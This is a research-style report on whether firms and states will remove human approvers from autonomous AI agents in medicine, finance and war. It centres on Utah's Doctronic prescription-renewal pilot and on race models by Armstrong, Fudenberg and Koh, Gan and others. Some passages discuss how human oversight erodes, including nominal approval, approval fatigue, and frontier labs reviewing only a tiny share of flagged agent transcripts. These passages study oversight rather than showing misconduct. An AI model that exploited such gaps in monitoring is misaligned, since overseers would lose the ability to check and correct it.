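# Will companies and governments hold back from deploying fully autonomous AI agents where the stakes are high?

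## What is being asked, and what the terms mean

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, spending money or steering a machine, and not only by answering questions. Companies and governments are using agents in fields like medicine, finance and war, where a single mistake can kill or ruin people. Observers disagree about whether they will keep a person to approve the agents' actions or remove that person once it becomes cheaper or faster to do without one.

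Utah is working through a decision of this kind. In January 2026 the state agreed with the company Doctronic to let an AI agent renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. The patient goes to a website, confirms their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history. The software checks a national pharmacy database, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but a Utah scheme lets officials waive state rules for AI companies, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

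In the trial's first phase, a doctor must authorise every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later the company will check 10% of cases, and after that only a random sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Over the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In April the state's medical licensing board called for the trial to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the trial continued. Seven months in, doctors were still reviewing every refill, though the company had said in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. By October, Utah had four such pilots and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's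 AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

The question calls for a prediction about behaviour, such as whether Doctronic and Utah will remove the doctor, whether a bank will remove the officer who approves each loan, or whether an army will remove the officer who approves each strike. Deployment means putting a system to real use, as distinct from developing or testing it. Utah calls its programme a pilot, but it counts as deployment because real patients take the drugs. High-stakes domains are fields where one wrong action can cause death, serious loss of rights or livelihood, or large-scale damage. Most of the roughly 190 drugs on Doctronic's list carry little risk, but some are riskier. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring questions about bleeding before every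 refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots.

Keeping the doctor involved can also harm patients, because someone who waits weeks for an appointment may run out of medicine. The same memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicine.

### Where the person stands

The usual terms for human control come from writing about weapons. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action, on the loop when a person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop when no person does either. A 2015 Human Rights Watch report, which the Future of Life Institute cites, also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that people were "effectively" out of the loop.

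Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a radar track as hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and computes the intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Similarly, Utah's officials can shut down the whole programme and clinical experts helped to choose the drugs, so people are in some loop there even if nobody reviews individual renewals. This forecast concerns whether a person is in the loop for each consequential action, such as a single renewal, payment or strike.

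Oversight that checks only a sample of cases is harder to classify. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives a different schedule from the one above, with review in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. A doctor who reads the file two days late can still call a patient who has a 90-day supply of the wrong tablet, and may prevent most of the harm. But if the first dose is the dangerous one, the review comes too late and the doctor is out of the loop. No one reviews the cases outside the sample.

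Approval can also be nominal, meaning too fast, uninformed or deferential to change outcomes. This problem is older than AI. In ordinary primary care, according to the Utah memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little attention to the individual patient, though national data on this are thin. The 91% agreement rate does not show whether Utah's reviewers are more attentive, since careful doctors checking a good system and tired doctors clicking "yes" could both produce it. It is more reassuring that the reviewers judged 31% of the agent's refusals overly cautious, which indicates that at least some of them were reading the files.

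### What "fully autonomous" means

Two scales of autonomy are useful here. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as software that can make plans suited to the context in unpredictable environments, and ranks them by how much control the AI model has over how the program runs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, ranks them by what is left for the user to do. Levels in the same row below therefore share a number but are not equivalent.

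| Level | What the model controls | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in the program's flow ("simple processor") | Operator: plans and directs the work, calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Which of several fixed paths the program takes ("router") | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Which function runs, and with what inputs ("tool call") | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
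| 4 | Which steps come next and when to stop ("multi-step agent") | Approver: steps in when the agent gets stuck or needs sign-off |
| 5 | New code, which the model writes and runs ("fully autonomous agent") | Observer: can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Full autonomy is the top level of both scales, but a system can reach the top of one and not the other. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs but waits for permission before each command is fully autonomous when judged by the model's control, but not by the user's role. Doctronic's agent would be the reverse if its doctor were removed. It picks from a short list of permitted actions, so it would never reach the highest level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but routine renewals would go through without anyone's approval.

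The forecast depends on the human role, so this report defines autonomy by that role. An agent is fully autonomous if it chooses and carries out consequential actions when no person approves each one or can stop the agent before it does harm. An off-switch counts as human control only if someone can use it in time.

For medicine, Liu and Liu (2026) draw the line in nearly the same place in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. Their five levels are supplying information (A0), giving advice (A1), taking actions that a human confirms (A2), bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). They place the "delegation boundary" between A2 and A3, where the system begins to act without a person authorising each case at the time. They classify each task and action separately, which seems right because one product might be at A3 for a blood-pressure tablet and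 at A2 for an anticoagulant.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. Knowing how good AI will become therefore does not tell us whether the doctor stays involved, because somebody has to decide that.

### The two forecasts

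People who expect the human approver to disappear argue that keeping one immediately adds wages and delay, while a rival without one can take customers or win the battle. Part of the harm from a mistake is also an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the actor who caused it. A firm or a general may therefore believe every warning and still deploy, because holding back alone would give the gain to somebody else without removing the danger. Formal models of races make this argument precise. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American, in *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, that by the time governments understand that agents could be dangerous, the agents' economic value may be too great for anyone to stop them. Michelle Mello, who teaches law and health policy at Stanford, describes a slower process in Stanford Law School's *Utah is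 experimenting with a new role for AI*, in which people in health care accept one use of AI and quickly end up with far more of it than anyone first had in mind.

The opposing forecast starts from the observation that organizations often suffer from the harm they cause. A hospital whose software kills a patient can expect a lawsuit, a higher insurance premium and fewer patients. Such incentives may restrain a firm even if it has no agreement with anyone. Where the harm falls on outsiders, a rule that binds all competitors can restrain them, because a hospital that keeps its doctors is at no competitive disadvantage if its rivals must keep theirs.

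Both camps assume that companies and governments mostly act in their own interests. They disagree about how much of the harm from an agent falls on whoever deployed it, and about how well rules restrain those who would benefit from breaking them.

Neither forecast settles what firms and states ought to do, which is the subject of much of the writing on autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues examine how ceding control to agents affects values such as accuracy, privacy, security and safety. They conclude that several risks grow with autonomy, and they find no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents. In their closing example, from 1980, American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes the same kind of argument.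 Even if such an argument is right, it will lead to restraint only if the people who decide accept it and are in a position to act on it, and the pessimists' main claim is that they are not in that position.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that buy things on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it.

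### Four reasons for not deploying

Why had the companies held back? The bare fact that an actor has not deployed something says little, because there are at least four possible reasons:

- The system does not work well enough.
- The actor would pay for the harm.
- A norm or a law forbids it.
- Rivals have agreed to hold back as well.

Only the last three can produce restraint, which means not deploying a system because of its dangers, even though deploying it would benefit the actor. Not deploying a system because it does not work is non-adoption, since the actor gives up no benefit. Restraint is unilateral when an actor holds back regardless of what its rivals do, as a firm might for fear of lawsuits, and collective when a rule or agreement also binds its rivals.

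Companies and governments often have more than one reason for holding back. Scientific American attributed the limited use of agents in early 2025 to both technical limitations and developers' wariness about high-stakes uses. The chief scientist of the software company Salesforce said he would be "very hesitant" to trust agents with legal sentencing. He may have been describing a weakness of the agents he knew, or a limit he would keep even with better ones. The difference matters because poor performance is the only reason that technical progress removes directly. The American Medical Association's new framework, on which Bruce reported in *AMA* (2026), requires evidence before agents are given clinical authority, so it restricts them now but allows for permission later. Utah's phases are similar, since the requirement that a doctor review every case is designed to be temporary. Better AI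 can even become a reason to reduce human involvement, because in some tasks, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out, a person who intervenes may make the result worse.

Progress in AI also weakens the fear of paying for harm, though less completely. A firm that thinks about liability compares its gain from an action with *p × h × s*, where *p* is the chance of a harmful error, *h* is the size of the harm and *s* is the share of it that the firm must bear. More reliable models lower *p*, and lawyers can lower *s* by writing terms that limit the firm's liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court upheld that cap, the firm would owe about as much for a prescription renewal that killed a patient as for one that did trivial harm. Utah's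 AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the trial, which would raise *s* again.

Laws and agreements do not lapse just because software improves, but people can waive or rewrite them when the software looks good, as Utah did. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, asked followers on LinkedIn when the federal drug regulator might allow prescribing without human intervention. Of 348 respondents, 36% said never and 34% said within two to five years. A self-selected poll is poor evidence of what the regulator will do, but the split is consistent with some respondents thinking of unreliability, which is temporary, and others of a prohibition they consider permanent.

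The most informative cases are therefore those where the system already works and the actor still has something to gain. If Doctronic's agent meets its targets and Utah still keeps a doctor involved in every renewal, that will count as restraint. Until the agent meets those targets, the doctor's presence isn't evidence for either forecast.

Each kind of evidence on this question has a weakness. Formal models show what follows if actors have certain incentives, but not whether real actors have them. Experiments and surveys record how people choose, or say they would choose, when little is at stake for them. History proves that restraint is possible, but it is prone to selection effects, the distortion that comes from studying cases because of how they turned out. Current deployments show what actors do, but don't separate deliberate restraint from simple non-adoption. The most direct test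 is whether limits hold under commercial or political pressure, but not many have faced it yet.

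## What models of racing predict

Suppose two companies sell automated prescription renewals, and each must decide whether to keep a doctor who approves every one. Dropping the doctor saves wages and time but makes a fatal mistake more likely, which would hurt both companies because patients would lose trust in automated renewals in general. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this situation. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's; all the payoffs are invented.

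In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | B keeps its doctor | B drops its doctor |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its doctor | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops its doctor | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its doctor, A earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its doctor, A earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore drops its doctor whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both drop their doctors and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping them.

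In a stag hunt, dropping the doctor alone is less tempting:

| | B keeps its doctor | B drops its doctor |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its doctor | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A drops its doctor | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B. There are two equilibria, one where both companies keep their doctors and one where both drop them. In each, neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. With these numbers, A should keep its doctor if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

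The two games need different remedies. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a promise to keep the doctor can't be relied on unless someone punishes a company that breaks it. In a stag hunt, each company only needs good reason to believe the other's promise, and an honest inspector might be enough. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt. They add that repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later.

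Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start from the prisoner's dilemma but find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a race between states to superintelligence is a stag hunt from the start, because a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for would also make the race extremely dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race might not be winner-takes-all, because even a country with a well-behaved AGI would face other risks of catastrophe when using it.

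Company leaders sometimes say they would hold back if their competitors did, as players in a stag hunt would. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, since that player also gains when everyone else holds back.

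### Cutting safety to win

The tables offer only two choices, while real developers can be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which caution varies:

1. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so caution costs a team some of its lead.
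4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4, for instance, means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as disaster. When the maximum capability, *μ*, is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

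The calculation is easiest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or stay at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *s*.

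Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

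Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. Each team wins less often, so it less often suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, while the gain from skipping a precaution stays the same. Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer because losing matters less. Information about the teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous, since a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to match the rival's risks.

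Adding teams reduces the danger, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *μ* = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win in a field of five.

In this model, every team regards disaster as the worst possible outcome and still accepts some risk of it, so fear of a shared disaster isn't enough to make teams fully cautious. But the teams choose only once and never see what the others chose, so no team can make its caution conditional on the others being careful too.

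### When firms can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any moment. Speed 1 is racing and speed 0 is a pause. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

While the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, no disaster can occur. Above it, disaster may strike at a rate called the hazard. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm crossed the threshold. Until a disaster occurs, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

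The firms might race forever. They might also pace, which from a tied start at the threshold means that both advance exactly as fast as safety does. (If one firm is ahead, the pacing strategy has the other race to catch up while the leader decides when to wait.)

Suppose, for example, that time is measured in years, the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, *α* − *β* = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.15.

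- If both firms pace, profits grow at half speed, or 0.05 a year. Each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profit.
- If both race, profits grow at 0.1 a year, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. Future profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.1 + *λ*) = 1/(0.05 + *λ*).

With no hazard of disaster, racing is worth 20 and pacing is worth 10. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.05, roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year, and pacing is worth more at any higher hazard.

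This only compares paths that the firms take together. It does not by itself show that neither firm would defect, since in a prisoner's dilemma too both players prefer the joint outcome that they fail to reach. To find out what each firm would do, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, and there *α* and *β* matter separately. Let *α* be 0.2 and *β* 0.1:

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
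|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| From 0.05 to 0.10 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.10 | Pacing, but not racing forever |

The lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth that a firm gives up when both firms slow down. Its rival's slowdown offsets part of its loss. The upper boundary is (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth that a leader gives up when it slows down alone. Between these boundaries, slowing down is worthwhile if both firms do it but not if only one does, as in the stag hunt.

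In that middle region, the threat of retaliation can keep both firms waiting. A firm that starts racing expects its rival to notice at once and race too, which would leave it with the value of joint racing, lower than what it had while both waited. Expectations also sustain racing, because a firm has no reason to wait if it expects its rival to race regardless. Below 0.05, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter a firm from breaking away, because that firm wants a race anyway.

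Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries, to 0.01 and 0.02 if *g* is 0.9 instead of 0.5. If safety is already far behind at the start, the leader prefers to keep racing. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so any concern for the public would make pacing easier. They also agree on the size of the hazard, though real firms may not. A firm that estimated it at 0.03 would race against one that estimated it at 0.08.

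In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about when firms deploy. In Tan's model, the first firm to deploy AGI gains almost everything, and a rival is already working toward deployment. A firm that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival causes it, so the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting and cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which firms deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan proposes holding only the deploying firm liable and requiring the winner to share the gains.

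The predictions differ because the models differ on what a rival does when a firm waits. In Tan's model, the rival carries on, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it may wait too, because it also wants to avoid the disaster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise found that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. The optimistic result seems right when rivals can see each other and have time to respond, while Tan's fits better when the first strike or the first product decides the outcome.

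### Hidden progress

Retaliation works only if firms can see a defection. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals may learn of an advance months late. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay *L* before a new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so the lead is permanent.

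With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.06, their formula implies that firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about two years. At a hazard of 0.08, the limit is about eight years. Firms can sustain pacing however long the delay if the hazard is above the upper boundary, and never if it is below the lower one. Racing remains an equilibrium for every delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator track it.

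Their earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, makes stopping permanent and reaches a similar result. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, each firm's racing can keep the other racing until disaster. This can also happen when the firms lack trust, with each thinking the other too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

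Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous, but the teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are and can't respond to what those rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. So an inspector who confirms that a competitor has slowed down is useful, while a ranking that shows a competitor just behind may not be.

Human oversight is probably harder to observe than a model's capability. A rival can test a new model once it is on sale, but can't easily tell whether a doctor who signs an AI's prescription renewals reads them first. A company could therefore keep oversight in name only, and defect while appearing to comply.

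### One careful lab among several

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds a numerical model of a race among three labs. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

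In the model, racing labs spend 50% on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, which is close to a halt, and the labs would finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, they would finish in 30 months with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

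Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before labs accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for the delay in profits. A racing lab requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points again make up for delayed profits, and 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. The other 7.5 points arise because waiting lowers a lab's odds of winning the race and raises its rivals' odds.

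One lab's restraint therefore achieves little. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, since they still gain by arriving early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. However, that result depends on Gan's assumption that labs choose one research share for the whole period. This prevents them from threatening to speed up if another lab cheats, the threat that sustains pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

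The 18-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to do this. The 69-month figure follows from these inputs and several others, such as how quickly safety research reduces danger.

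If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still reduces the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no level of competition leads labs to settle on the assumed 50%. We can therefore be more confident that a common rule reduces risk than about how much it does.

Adding rivals speeds up the race here too. Going from two labs to four cuts the time from about 28 months to under 15 and raises the risk from 53% to 81%. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

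Gan also tried raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety research from 5% to 25%. Labs responded by racing harder, and the risk fell only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to slow labs only a little.

### When carelessness hurts only the careless

In the models described so far, one firm's disaster ruins everybody. In the main model of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), it ruins only the firm that took the risk. Safe players pay for precautions and develop at speed 1. Unsafe players skip them and develop at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than work out a best strategy, so successful behaviour spreads, as in biological evolution.

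In a race with a large prize close at hand, two safe players who finish together split the prize. Two unsafe players also split it, *v* times as fast, but each loses its half to a setback with probability *p*. Players are therefore better off all being safe than all being unsafe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safety spreads only when *p* is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*v*), because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback.

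If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, caution spreads without a regulator. Below 0.33, the players are better off taking the risk. Between the two, carelessness spreads even though everyone would gain from caution. More teams widen this middle range, because a larger group is more likely to contain a careless team that wins the prize.

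Private risk can restrain firms, but in a close race it has to be very high. The finding on low risks also calls for caution, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the players earn. This leaves out harm to others, such as a patient killed by a careless company. They did test a version in which the racers share the setback, but this did not change the thresholds for a nearby prize.

When the prize is remote and most of the money comes from ordinary sales along the way, safe players do well unless the risk of a setback and the risk of being caught are both low. Prescription renewals and bank loans probably fit this case better, since competition in them has no end point and an inspector can return every month. A race for AGI, or a battle that the faster side wins, is closer to a short race.

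### From speed to delegation

None of these models includes a person who approves an AI's actions. Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose a speed, and Gan's labs choose how to allocate computing power. A company could develop AI slowly and let its agents act alone, or race while requiring a person to approve what its agents do. The claim that racing leads companies to remove human approval needs a further argument, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

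They argue that requiring human approval puts a company at a disadvantage against rivals that have dropped it, which pushes the company to drop it too. As more decisions run at machine speed, people struggle to keep up, and their approval becomes slower by comparison and less well informed. That gives companies a reason to remove still more of it. Military commanders face the same pressure. They may prefer a world in which every side automates less but not trust the enemy to hold back. Leaders who see a war as a struggle for survival might accept a 10% chance of human extinction over a 99% chance of defeat.

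Hendrycks and his co-authors add an argument from natural selection, which they apply chiefly to AI systems. The argument also applies to the organizations that use those systems, where selection can spread delegation even if few managers would choose it. Selection requires variation, a way of passing traits on, and a difference in how fast the variants spread. Companies differ in how much they delegate, managers copy methods that succeed, and companies with lower costs grow. After some years, companies that stopped requiring human approval might dominate a market in which most managers had wanted to keep it.

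This works only if delegating companies really do come out ahead. Let *w* be what one approval costs in wages and delay, *p*₀ the chance of a harmful error without an approver, and *p*₁ the chance with one. With *h* and *s* as in the earlier liability formula (the harm and the company's share of it), dropping the approver pays when

*w* > (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *h* × *s*.

Suppose having a person approve an agent's action costs $5 and lowers the chance of a $1 million harm from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Each approval then prevents $10 of expected harm. A company that bears the whole harm keeps its approver, but one that bears 30% drops the approver because it would save only $3 for the $5 it spends. Competition alone therefore doesn't determine whether companies keep approvers, because it can also favour the careful company when the careless one has to pay for the harm it causes. This effect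 is weaker when harms are rare. A company without an approver might process tens of thousands of cases before the first death, and by then its rivals may have dropped their approvers too or gone out of business.

Removing human approval also saves a larger share of a project's time as the rest of the work speeds up. If a project takes 90 hours of work and 10 hours of approval, removing the approval saves a tenth of the time. If AI does the work ten times as fast, the work takes 9 hours and approval still takes 10, so removing the approval saves more than half. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to companies that use AI agents to develop AI.

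Their evidence supports part of the prediction. Anthropic has reported that sessions of its AI model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues infer that people review about 0.0001% of the agents' activity or less. People have largely given up routine review, but senior staff still make the few decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as whether to release a model.

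The 80% figure is less striking than it looks, because an idle session wastes little if one engineer is running a dozen at once. It also doesn't show that competition is the cause, since a company with no rivals would want to keep its agents busy too.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains how human oversight can weaken even without a race. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also lose the skills needed to catch mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills fresh. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which better machines leave their operators less prepared to handle failures.

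If competition removes approvers, a rule that binds every company should keep them in place, but they may still stop making a difference if fatigue wears them down. A race would worsen the fatigue by giving each person more to approve in less time, though approvers could tire without one. For example, Doctronic's doctors could go on signing every renewal, as Utah's first phase requires, while reading fewer and fewer of the files.

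## Why firms and states might hold back without an agreement

Competition gives a company a reason to drop its human approvers, but the company also bears the consequences of what its agents do without them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think those consequences will usually outweigh the competitive pressure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where errors are serious. They expect firms to keep control of their systems mainly out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth running. They think regulation should cover the cases where self-interest is not enough.

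However, they don't expect firms to keep a person approving every action. They write that this gives up most of the benefit of automation, so usually either the person ends up approving actions without real review or the firm loses out to a less safe competitor. This is close to what the racing argument predicts. They expect less burdensome controls to last: monitors that call a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, limits on what an agent can access, and periodic audits. Narayanan repeated the point in September 2026, writing that people need not be in the loop on every task if the whole process has enough points for oversight. He thought this approach could fail if AI developed its own successors with no person involved.

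Only some of these controls would prevent full autonomy. A monitor who can stop an agent in time keeps a human on the loop, but an auditor who reads its logs every quarter does not. These optimists therefore only partly disagree with the pessimists about who will approve each loan or prescription.

### Slow progress on reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting organizations to use those products. The later steps take longer. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Where errors are dangerous, developers also can't let a system learn by failing. The program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar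 cycle of practice and correction, because safety limited how fast each round of trials could grow.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Narayanan's team used 10 to 12 measures of reliability, such as whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that someone can undo. Capability rose sharply over the period, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

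A single accuracy score doesn't show this difference. An agent that scores 70% may succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, so a hospital can give it only those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, so someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have any two of three properties: general-purpose, automated, and used where the stakes are high. Doctronic's agent fits this pattern because it comes close to automating a risky decision by doing only one narrow job.

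Some large companies that use AI agents also leave the final judgment to people. According to *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026), agents at the utility Duke Energy coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 agents work in sequence to help draft credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.

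These cases don't yet show restraint. A bank whose agents would make bad loans loses nothing by keeping its loan officers. Organizations can also leave a good system unused for reasons unrelated to danger. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a program from the health-records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but performed poorly in hospitals. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* cites a 2026 test of the program's second version, which ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 82% to 92% of the time. The paper argues that even accurate models fail when hospitals have not settled who acts on a warning and who is responsible for the result. Clinicians then open the alerts only to dismiss them.

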